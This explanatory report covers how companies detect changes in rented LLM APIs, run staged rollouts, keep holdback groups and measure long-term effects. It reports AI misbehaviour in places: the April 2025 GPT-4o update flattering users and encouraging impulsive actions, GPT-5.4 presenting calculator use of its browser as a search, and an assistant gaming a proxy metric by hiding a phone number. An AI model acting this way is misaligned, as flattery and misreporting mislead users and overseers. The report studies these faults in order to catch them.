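A company that rents its model from a provider may not know when the provider changes it. Repeating a benchmark is an expensive way to find out. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Low scores are also hard to interpret, and according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a provider can keep its benchmark results close to the original model's by sending only some requests to a cheaper one.

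The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs only one token per answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some providers return the highest ones with the answer. The researchers send the letter "x" and record the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests because a server's other traffic affects the calculation, so the test compares averages over several requests.

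To test how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, for example by training them a little further or deleting some of their weights. AUC measures how well a method ranks altered models above unaltered ones, and random guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
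| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much more certain than the difference in accuracy. The researchers then watched 189 live endpoints, each one model from one provider, for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none gave details, although one said that it makes changes regularly. The method's main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

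Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that the model may give either one even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If the two tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 for $67 for the best alternative that uses only text.

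The team checked 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days, and eight showed a lasting change. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different model. The other seven may be real, but without such records nobody outside the companies can tell how many are false alarms. Some changes also escape detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tested three other methods on models whose weights the researchers had stored at lower precision, as providers may do to save money. None reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

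These methods detect changes, but they don't show whether a change is an improvement or a fault. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a superficial difference in how the provider converted tokens to text. The methods can also miss harmful changes. A setting that cuts answers short may not affect the first token, and a one-letter prompt barely tests an assistant's memory or its search of the returns policy. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from a stored copy.

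The refund shop retrains every weekend, so it would expect a change on Monday. A change on Wednesday would be unexpected, and a good reason to run the full set of canary tasks immediately. The shop can therefore use a check that costs a few dollars a year to decide when to run the full set, which is more expensive.

### Why complaints can't replace fixed tasks

The shop could count customer complaints instead, since customers test the whole live system for free, but their standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this change on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can choose either answer, call it a tie or vote that "both are bad". The study covers 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions.

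For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both years, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. When people chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, so they had not become worse at telling good answers from bad.

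Chen and colleagues found a rise of 1.30 points a month even for easy English questions, and 1.57 after adjusting for the subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, so harder questions don't seem to explain it. The same voters grew harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the change didn't come simply from different people joining. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. The log doesn't contain the text of the prompts, so these tests may have missed some change in the questions. The study also doesn't show whether voters expected more or just looked more closely.

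A company that relied on each model's own votes would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models had got worse. Subtracting the trend in votes on other unchanged models removed most of this false decline, reducing the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The shop could similarly show some customers answers from its frozen baseline, without telling them, and compare their ratings with the live system's ratings from the same week. Arena's voters like comparing AI models, and the data end in August 2024, so the shop's customers may well change at a different rate.

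Ratings from different months are also risky as training data. An answer that a customer approved last year might get a thumbs-down from the same customer today, and a model trained on both ratings would learn from two different standards.

### When users notice first

User complaints are worth listening to because users have often noticed problems before the company's tests detected them. They were the first to notice the Claude Code problems of 2026. In August 2025, reports of worse answers from Claude prompted the investigation that found the three serving bugs, although Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback.

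OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn. Complaints about its coding agent, Codex, increased after it launched a new model for the agent on 15 September, but staff saw nothing wrong in their own use or in the main product metrics. A week of full-time investigation found several small causes, including the older hardware, but no single large one. Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, and more sessions were doing this over time. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A bug in how the software selected tokens also made the model switch languages mid-answer, in what OpenAI believes was under 0.25% of sessions.

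The complaints pointed to real faults, but they couldn't show how much worse Codex had become or whether some complaints were due to rising standards. They became more useful once OpenAI could link each report to the hardware that had produced the answer. Tibo describes engineers using this information to sort through more than 100 reports a day.

Canary tasks have the opposite weakness: they measure known problems well but miss anything nobody thought to include. The shop should therefore turn each confirmed complaint into a new canary task or a new check on the existing ones. For example, after a customer reports an answer that switches to Korean, a program can scan every canary answer for the same fault. If the fault affects 0.25% of runs, 200 runs a day have a 39% chance of catching it on the first day and a 97% chance within a week, even though the fault would hardly change the average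 score.

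## Releasing a change in stages

Canary tasks test a version that customers are already using, whereas a staged rollout can catch a fault while most of them are still on the old version. The refund shop is too small to show this well, because 1% of its 1,000 weekly questions is only ten. Suppose instead that a large retailer runs the same assistant for 100,000 customers a week, each of whom asks one question and rates the answer. It might plan these stages:

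| Stage | What it can reveal | Compare with | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running (customers see only the old version's answers) | Wrong facts, changed behaviour, slow or failed requests | The old version's answers to the same questions | Staff have marked a sample of the answers that differ and found no new serious error |
| Canary release to 1% | Crashes, broken tools, sharp falls in quality | An equally large group on the old version | No alarm has gone off, and the stage has included a busy period |
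| Larger shares, up to 50% | Small losses, and faults that affect few customers | An equally large group in the same week | A full week has passed, and the worst loss consistent with the data is below a limit set in advance |
| Everyone | Faults under full load, very rare harms | Earlier canary-task scores, and a small group still on the old version | No stage follows, so the old version stays ready for a rollback |

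### Shadow running

The new version answers each question as it arrives, but the customer sees only the old version's answer. Both versions get the same questions, so the retailer can find the ones they answer differently and have staff check those answers against the returns policy. The retailer also has to disconnect the new version from any tool that takes real actions, because if both versions could issue refunds, a customer might get two.

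Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that the company runs shadow tests for more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning. The automatic tests mainly check whether a new model's predictions have drifted, and teams can add their own. Uber doesn't report how many bad models these tests caught or missed.

Shadow running can't show how customers react to the new version. If the new version asks a customer when she bought the item, she never sees the question, and her next message replies to the old version. The comparison therefore works best for one answer at a time.

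OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar method that uses past conversations. OpenAI removes the old model's last answer, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts how often the new answers contain any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. After release, it repeats the count on live conversations to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from several GPT-5 models, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

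Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared these forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, and with the assumption that nothing would change. For types of banned content whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the usual tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming no change. They also greatly underestimated how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, which is a reason to run a shadow version on the live system where possible.

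Agents are harder to replay because repeating their tool calls could change live systems. In a test based on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second language model imitated the tools' responses. It had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only services. When another model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The method still can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

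### What a small group can show

A canary release is the first stage in which customers react to the new version. The retailer should assign versions at random by customer rather than by request, so that no conversation switches versions halfway through. It should compare customers on the new version with customers on the old version during the same hours, rather than with last week's figures, because a sale or a delivery problem also affects satisfaction.

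A 1% stage is good at revealing faults that affect many conversations. Uber, for example, automatically withdraws a new model if errors, delays or processor use exceed set limits. Small losses of quality are much harder to detect. Suppose satisfaction falls from 80.0% to 79.2%. By the sample-size rule for benchmarks, the retailer needs this many customers in each group:

16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.008² = 40,000

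With 1,000 new customers a week in the canary group, collecting 40,000 ratings from different people would take 40 weeks. The ratings have to come from different people because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.5, five ratings from each of 8,000 people give only about as much information as 13,000 independent ratings.

Rare harms are also hard to catch because they may not occur during a small release. If the new version gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 37% chance of seeing no cases in the first 10,000 conversations, from (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000. The retailer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case, and someone would still have to recognise it. Showing that a harm has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 240,000 conversations in each group.

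The table shows what the retailer could learn in one week at each share, with an equally large comparison group.

| Share on the new version | Customers in each group | Smallest fall in satisfaction it can reliably detect | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 harm occurs at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5.1 points | 10% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.3 points | 39% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1.6 points | 63% |
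| 25% | 25,000 | 1.0 points | 92% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 0.7 points | 99% |

Choosing a better measurement can help more than enlarging the group. In the refund example, one retraining increased wrong promises of 30 days from 10% to 18% of sale-return answers. Staff could detect that rise by checking about 300 sale-return answers from each version. If a tenth of customers ask about sale returns, the 5% stage produces 500 such answers in a week. Customer ratings at the same stage would show no clear change.

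### Moving to larger shares

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn tried to make its rollouts faster and safer. The company ran over 5,000 tests a year, and its teams stayed at almost every share of users, whether 5% or 50%, for about six days. Many were waiting at small shares for a statistically significant result.

Waiting like this can cost more than running a larger test. In one of their examples, a change reduces revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of traffic for two weeks would not detect the loss, but testing it on 50% for two days would. The two-week test also exposes more traffic to the change, equivalent to 1.4 days of the whole site's traffic rather than one day. Running a test for longer adds little precision after the first week, probably because many of the same people keep coming back.

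Xu and colleagues therefore recommend moving quickly through the small stages once the risk looks low, then staying for at least a week at the share that gives the most precise comparison, usually 50%. A single day would give too much weight to heavy users, and people's first reactions to a new design may fade. Any later steps only check that the servers can handle the load, and should take a day or less.

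That advice suits a website where serious faults show up quickly. An assistant that answers health questions could do a lot of harm in a week at 50%, so its operator might spend longer at 5% and have experts mark the answers.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't by itself justify moving to the next stage. Suppose the retailer will accept a loss of up to one point, and satisfaction with the new version is 0.3 points lower. With 1,000 customers in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.8 points worse to 3.2 points better. With 50,000 in each group, it runs from 0.8 points worse to 0.2 points better. Only the second interval rules out a loss of more than one point. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* applies the same principle, counting a neutral result as informative only if the test had enough statistical power.

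The retailer also has to watch metrics other than the one it hopes to improve. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that the company rolls back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent regressions in secondary metrics, such as crash rates. But if the retailer checks 100 metrics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about five false alarms even when the versions are identical. It should choose in advance a few metrics that can stop the rollout, and require stronger evidence before acting on the others.

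Some faults will still appear only after the full release. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that this is inevitable because laboratory tests can't cover the full range of real use, and describes a way to find such faults from users' responses.

### Keeping each group's data separate

A comparison between two groups assumes that neither group's treatment affects the other group. An adaptive AI system breaks this assumption if both versions learn from the same data. Suppose the old version wrongly promises 30 days in 10 of its 100 sale-return answers, and the new one does so in 30 of its 100. The retailer then retrains both versions on the answers that customers approved. As in the refund shop, this doubles the odds of a wrong answer.

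| Training data | Old version's wrong answers after retraining | New version's wrong answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | 18% | 46% |
| Shared by both groups | 33% | 33% |

After both versions retrain on shared data, the test shows no difference between them. Customers assigned to the safer version also hear the false answer nearly twice as often as they would with separate data. A shared memory can cause the same problem within minutes, because the old version may retrieve the new version's saved answers as examples.

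Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this contamination in a live recommendation system with millions of users. Some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recent content, while others kept the old one. In the countries that kept the old algorithm, people engaged more with recent content if their country's past viewing overlapped more with that of the countries using the new one.

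Shared data can even make the worse version win. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove this in a simple mathematical model in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. Suppose one version always recommends the product with the best results so far, while another sometimes tries alternatives. On its own, the first can get stuck on a poor product after a few unlucky results and never find a better one. In a test with shared data, only the second version risks poor results by trying alternatives, but the first also learns from what it finds. The first version then looks better, although it would do worse if everyone had it. The ranking stays correct if the worse version's fault is trying too many alternatives.

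They also suggest that if overall results get worse as the apparent winner's share grows during a staged rollout, the test may have picked the wrong version. The retailer would have to rule out other causes, such as a change in season.

The simplest remedy is to give each group its own copy of the memory and training data at the start, and let each version add only to its own copy. The groups should be the same size, because a version that learns from 1,000 customers may do worse than one that learns from 99,000 just because it has less data. Brennan and colleagues mention a design that compares two equal groups, while everyone else stays on the old version and is left out of the analysis. The retailer then needs extra storage and training, and both versions learn from less data than usual.

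*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a way to train both versions on all the data. In the paper's example, a video site tests a formula that favours videos people watch for longer. The new formula recommends more long videos, so the shared data contain more of them, which changes the predictions for both groups. Si trains a separate model to estimate the chance that each record came from the new version's group, then weights the record accordingly. If the groups are equal and a record has an 80% chance of coming from the new version, it gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when training the new version and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when training the old one. The method worked well in simulations, but it depends on estimating those chances accurately.

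The retailer could instead stop both versions from learning during the test. This prevents contamination but hides the feedback loop. In the example above, the retailer would see that the new version gets 30% of answers wrong, but not that retraining raises this to 46%.

### How well staged release catches crashes

The best measurements of staged release come from ordinary software. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, so when machines failed, engineers had to work out which update was responsible, if any. The system compares the times and locations of faults with those of updates. It discounts faults that began before an update, and stops the update if the damage linked to it is large enough. A fast check covers the hour before and after an update and takes about five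 minutes. A slower one looks for delayed faults over 30 days.

Gandalf's results differ for two kinds of updates. For software on the machines that host customers' programs, it caught 155 critical failures over eight months in 2018. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. The paper reports 100% recall, meaning Gandalf missed no real faults, but this counts only high-impact outages. 99.2% of the updates it flagged as suspicious never got past the early stages into full production.

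Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 regional updates to the services that manage the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real faults, so its precision was 37/39, or 94.9%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, but by the usual definition recall was also 94.9%, because Gandalf caught 37 of 39 real faults. The 99.8% figure is close to the share of all decisions that were not misses.

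Two of the cases show why the stages need time and why their alarms need authority:

- An update to networking software caused crashes between 24 and 72 hours after its installation. Gandalf caught the problem in the canary stage, but a check that lasted only a few hours would have missed it.
- One team believed that an alarm in the canary stage had nothing to do with its update, and the release manager asked to override it. Gandalf raised the same alarm in the next stage, and the team then found that the update was at fault.

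Gandalf can also identify the wrong cause. One faulty update deleted a folder without causing any immediate problem. A later update failed because it needed that folder, so Gandalf linked the failure to the later update.

The system relies on clear signals such as crashes, restarts and failed requests, but a polite, false answer about returns produces none of these. No AI company appears to have published comparable precision and recall figures for staged releases of its models in 2025 or 2026. Uber reports how many of its models go through shadow tests, OpenAI reports the accuracy of its forecasts, and Spotify's 42% figure doesn't measure how many bad changes its teams missed.

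### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o with offline evaluations, expert testers and a small group of users, but still released a model that flattered people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data.

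Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

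The checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none of those used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testers | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and chosen a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, thought HH went too far in prolonging conversations and praising the user.

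The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considers that decision the company's biggest mistake.

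The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

1. On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it completed it the next day.
2. Over the weekend, the company monitored early use and feedback. Many users complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.
3. Late on Sunday night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly.
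4. On Monday 28 April, it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test ran as designed, but it measured the proxy that had gone wrong. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by thumbs-up ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The test probably had enough users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even 0.1% of them would have been 500,000 people. OpenAI needed a separate measure of sycophancy, such as how often each version praised a bad business plan. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

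The rollback didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, known internally as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. The company said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

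OpenAI was still under pressure to increase use. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had done well on a similar measure, and that kind of evidence had persuaded OpenAI to launch it. The company's new rules would have to work even when the same kind of evidence favored a launch.

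## Measuring harm that takes months to appear

Suppose the large retailer's new assistant persuades each customer to buy 2% more, but some regret their purchases, and an extra 0.5% of customers leave every month. After two weeks, total sales are up 1.7%. They return to their old level after about four months and are 4% below it after a year (1.02 × 0.995¹² ≈ 0.96). A two-week test would measure sales correctly but lead the retailer to choose the worse version.

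First reactions can mislead even when nobody leaves. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways this happens. Early results look too good when interest in a new technology later fades (novelty), and too poor when people use something more as they adopt it (primacy). *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, reports that a test of badges at Pinterest raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a similar decline in a 20-week test of a new search panel with 3.6 million WeChat users. One forecasting method kept overestimating the panel's effect because it missed the decline.

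In an adaptive AI system, the feedback loop also takes time to compound errors. Suppose the retailer's old and new versions both start with 2% of sale-return answers wrong. The old version stays the same, while each weekly retraining multiplies the new version's odds of a wrong answer by 1.2. Staff check 500 of these answers from each version every week.

| Weeks of retraining | Wrong answers, new version | Gap between versions, in standard errors |
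|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5.7% | 3.1 |
| 13 | 17.9% | 8.7 |

After two weeks, the gap looks like noise. After three months, nobody could miss it, provided some customers are still on the old version.

### Google's study of ad blindness

People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this "ads blindness" on Google's search pages. Running an A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because showing more ads also changes the number of clicks immediately, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The learned effect is often much smaller, so even a slight change in the immediate effect can hide it. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, so they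 changed the design of the experiment.

Their first solution was to give both groups the same version once the test had ended. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from what each group saw during the test. This method takes months to produce a result.

Google added another group to follow the learning as it happened. Every day, it picked a new random set of browsers from a large pool that normally got the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. It compared these with browsers that had been getting the new version all along. Both groups saw the same kind of page on the same day, so they differed only in their past exposure to the new version.

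Invented figures show how the comparisons fit together. Version A has few ads and version B has many.

| Version people are used to | Version they see today | Ad clicks per 100 searches |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 |
| A | B | 13 |
| B | B | 12 |
| B | A | 9.2 |

The immediate effect of version B is 3 extra clicks (13 − 10). The learned effect is a loss of 1 click when everyone sees B (12 − 13), or 0.8 when everyone sees A (9.2 − 10). An ordinary A/B test would show only the net gain of 2 clicks.

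Hohnhold and colleagues applied the daily comparison to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each group, people's willingness to click gradually moved towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they saw. The studies typically took about three months each. The learned effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Google tracked the groups with browser cookies, so the results could partly reflect peculiarities of people who rarely clear them. The researchers consider this unlikely because ad quality reliably predicted whether people would become more or less willing to click.

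*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which Pandora, an internet radio service, played different numbers of ads to almost 35 million listeners for 21 months. A one-month test would have shown the right direction of the effect, but listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as it would have suggested.

The retailer could use Google's daily comparison to find out whether its customers gradually stop trusting the assistant. But if the assistant keeps a memory of each customer, the comparison also includes the effect of that memory. To separate that effect from any loss of trust, the retailer would have to switch off personal memory in both groups for the day.

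### Fewer notifications and other reversals

For more than a year, Meta tested a Facebook filter that sent people only the notifications it rated as relevant to them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, people who got fewer notifications spent less time on Facebook than the control group at first, but more after a year. The filter would have failed a two-week test based on time spent. Perhaps people learned that the remaining notifications were worth opening, which would be the reverse of ad blindness. Sigerson and colleagues report only the direction of the two results, not their size.

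*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes two similar cases. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. The YouTube figures and Facebook's two-year result come from books rather than published experiments, so they are hard to check.

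Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted did not consider them a widespread problem, and thought that publications exaggerate how often they happen because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. But companies run few long experiments, and teams usually stop a test early when the effect is very large, so the rate is unknown.

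The experts named changes to content quality as one area where reversals are more likely. An update to an assistant often changes the quality of its answers, so assistants may be more at risk than the average website. This is an analogy, since all of these experiments concern ads, feeds, notifications or search. On chatbots, Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem "may exist" when a company changes the model or its system prompt. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o ended too soon to show whether it does.

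In one experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A similar reversal might happen with a chatbot. A company that counted questions to its assistant as a sign of success could mistake the extra questions people ask after poor answers for an improvement.

### Running a holdback group

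To catch a late reversal, the retailer needs a randomly chosen holdback group, which can be small. The other customers are so numerous that chance hardly affects their average, so the retailer needs only half as many people in the holdback group as the sample-size rule for two equal groups requires:

*n* = 8*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Suppose 60% of the retailer's customers normally order again within six months, and the retailer wants to detect a difference of one percentage point. It needs 8 × 0.6 × 0.4/0.01² = 19,200 people, or about 1% of its customers if it has two million.

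How long to keep the group depends on how quickly people react. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to have half of its final effect on the number of daily users. If half of the remaining effect then appears each month, a two-week test shows 29% of the final effect, a three-month test 88% and a six-month test 98%. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms that use holdback groups to set team goals typically do so over 6 to 12 months. A retailer whose customers order twice a year may need to keep the group longer than a social network would.

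New customers should join the group at the same random rate as existing ones. Pandora did this, so its results covered people who had never known the old number of ads. Facebook has kept a group without ads since 2013 by assigning 0.5% of people to it when they sign up.

The Facebook group also shows why the choice of measurement matters. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) found that users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users without them. But when the researchers offered users money to give up Facebook for a month, the median user with ads wanted $31.04 and the median user without ads wanted $31.95, a difference well within the margin of error. Someone measuring only time spent might have concluded that ads made the service noticeably worse, even though the study found no clear difference in how much users valued it.

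However, the researchers surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the previous month, so they missed anyone the ads had already driven away. The retailer should therefore count every customer it assigned to each group, including those who never came back. Besides repeat orders, it could measure refused returns and calls to human staff, and have someone check a sample of answers each month.

If the new version is better, the holdback group gets worse answers during the test. Suppose the new version gets two more answers right in every 100, and the holdback group asks 1,000 questions a week. Over six months, the group would get 520 wrong answers that the new version would have got right. If the new version is instead worse by the same amount, the other customers would get about 51,000 extra wrong answers in that time. A small holdback group is therefore easy to justify for ordinary questions,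 but not when the old version has a known fault that could seriously hurt someone. The retailer should give everyone urgent safety fixes and end the test early if the holdback group is clearly worse off. It also has to keep the old version running, which takes engineers' time.

### When the old version ages

A version of an adaptive AI system that stays frozen for six months becomes outdated. Suppose a tenth of a retailer's customers now ask about policies that the retailer introduced after it froze the old version.

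| Questions | Share | Frozen version correct | Live version correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| About new policies | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| All others | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Total | 100% | 84% | 87.3% |

The live version looks 3.3 points better, although its updates have made it worse at nine tenths of its work. Scoring the two kinds of question separately reveals the loss. The retailer can also give the old version the new policy documents without changing its weights, prompts or memory, so that the comparison measures the effects of learning rather than access to the latest documents.

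Letting the old version keep learning brings back the data problems of A/B tests. If the two versions share data, the new version's errors have months to spread to the old one, and if their data is kept separate, the old version learns from only 1% of customers. Sigerson and colleagues list systems that evolve during an experiment, even when nobody is actively changing them, as an unsolved problem.

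A single holdback group also measures the combined effect of every update since it began. This helps catch many small losses, but it doesn't show which updates caused them. The retailer could start a new group every three months and freeze it at the version then in use. If customers on January's and April's versions do equally well and those on July's do worse, the harm probably came from updates made between April and July. Four groups of 1% each would hold back 4% of the retailer's customers.

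### Predicting late results from early ones

Most teams can't wait six months before every release, so they rely on surrogate measures, early signals chosen because they predicted late outcomes in past experiments. Suppose the retailer's old tests show that whenever an update cut calls to human staff by one point in the first week, repeat orders were half a point higher six months later. The team would then predict that a new version that cuts calls by two points will raise repeat orders by one point.

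*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) describes a way to combine several early signals into one such measure. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the early value of the outcome itself, such as repeat orders in the first two weeks, is often hard to improve on. Netflix tested this kind of forecast on 200 past experiments with its personalisation algorithms. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that forecasts from two weeks of data led to the same release decision as two months of data about 95% of the time.

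That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The two-month results justified releasing 79% of the versions that the forecasts would have released, and the forecasts identified 65% of all the versions worth releasing. If all three figures describe the same decisions, only about 96 of every 1,000 versions were worth releasing, so rejecting every version would have been right about 90% of the time. The forecasts would have released 62 of those 96, rejected the other 34, and released 17 versions by mistake. Two months is also too short to show a reversal like the one in Facebook's two-year test.

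Chance can make a surrogate look better than it is. If one group in an old test happened to include more loyal customers, its early and late figures would both be high even if the update did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this makes two measures look strongly linked even in fake experiments, where researchers assign users to groups at random and change nothing. One remedy is to split each past test's customers into two random halves, then take the early figure from one half and the late figure from the other.

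A surrogate can also stop working once a team optimises for it. An early signal is reliable only if the update affects the late outcome through that signal. One of the experts gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the notification hasn't given anyone a reason to stay. Similarly, the retailer's assistant could cut calls to staff by no longer mentioning the phone number. The forecast for repeat orders would rise, while customers with unsolved problems went elsewhere. Overoptimised reward models fail for a similar reason.

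An adaptive AI system may find such a shortcut without anyone intending it, long after the retailer last checked the surrogate. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes scoring a surrogate's reliability and looking for groups of users for whom it fails. But the retailer still needs some long experiments to test the forecasts. It could record the forecast for each release and check it against the holdback group's results six months later. If repeat orders keep falling short of the forecasts, the retailer should stop using calls to staff to justify releases.

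## Stopping, rolling back and removing what the error left behind

If the holdback group is clearly better off, the retailer will want to return everyone to the old version. But a rollback doesn't remove what the faulty version has already written, and an adaptive AI system may learn from it.

Suppose the refund shop discovers in the fourth week that its assistant gets 47% of sale-return questions wrong. It restores the first week's version, which gets 10% wrong, and keeps retraining every weekend. If it trains only on the latest week's approved answers, the error rate returns to 47% after three retrainings. If it trains on every approved answer since the start (about 93 wrong and 154 right), the error rate jumps to 38% at the first retraining.

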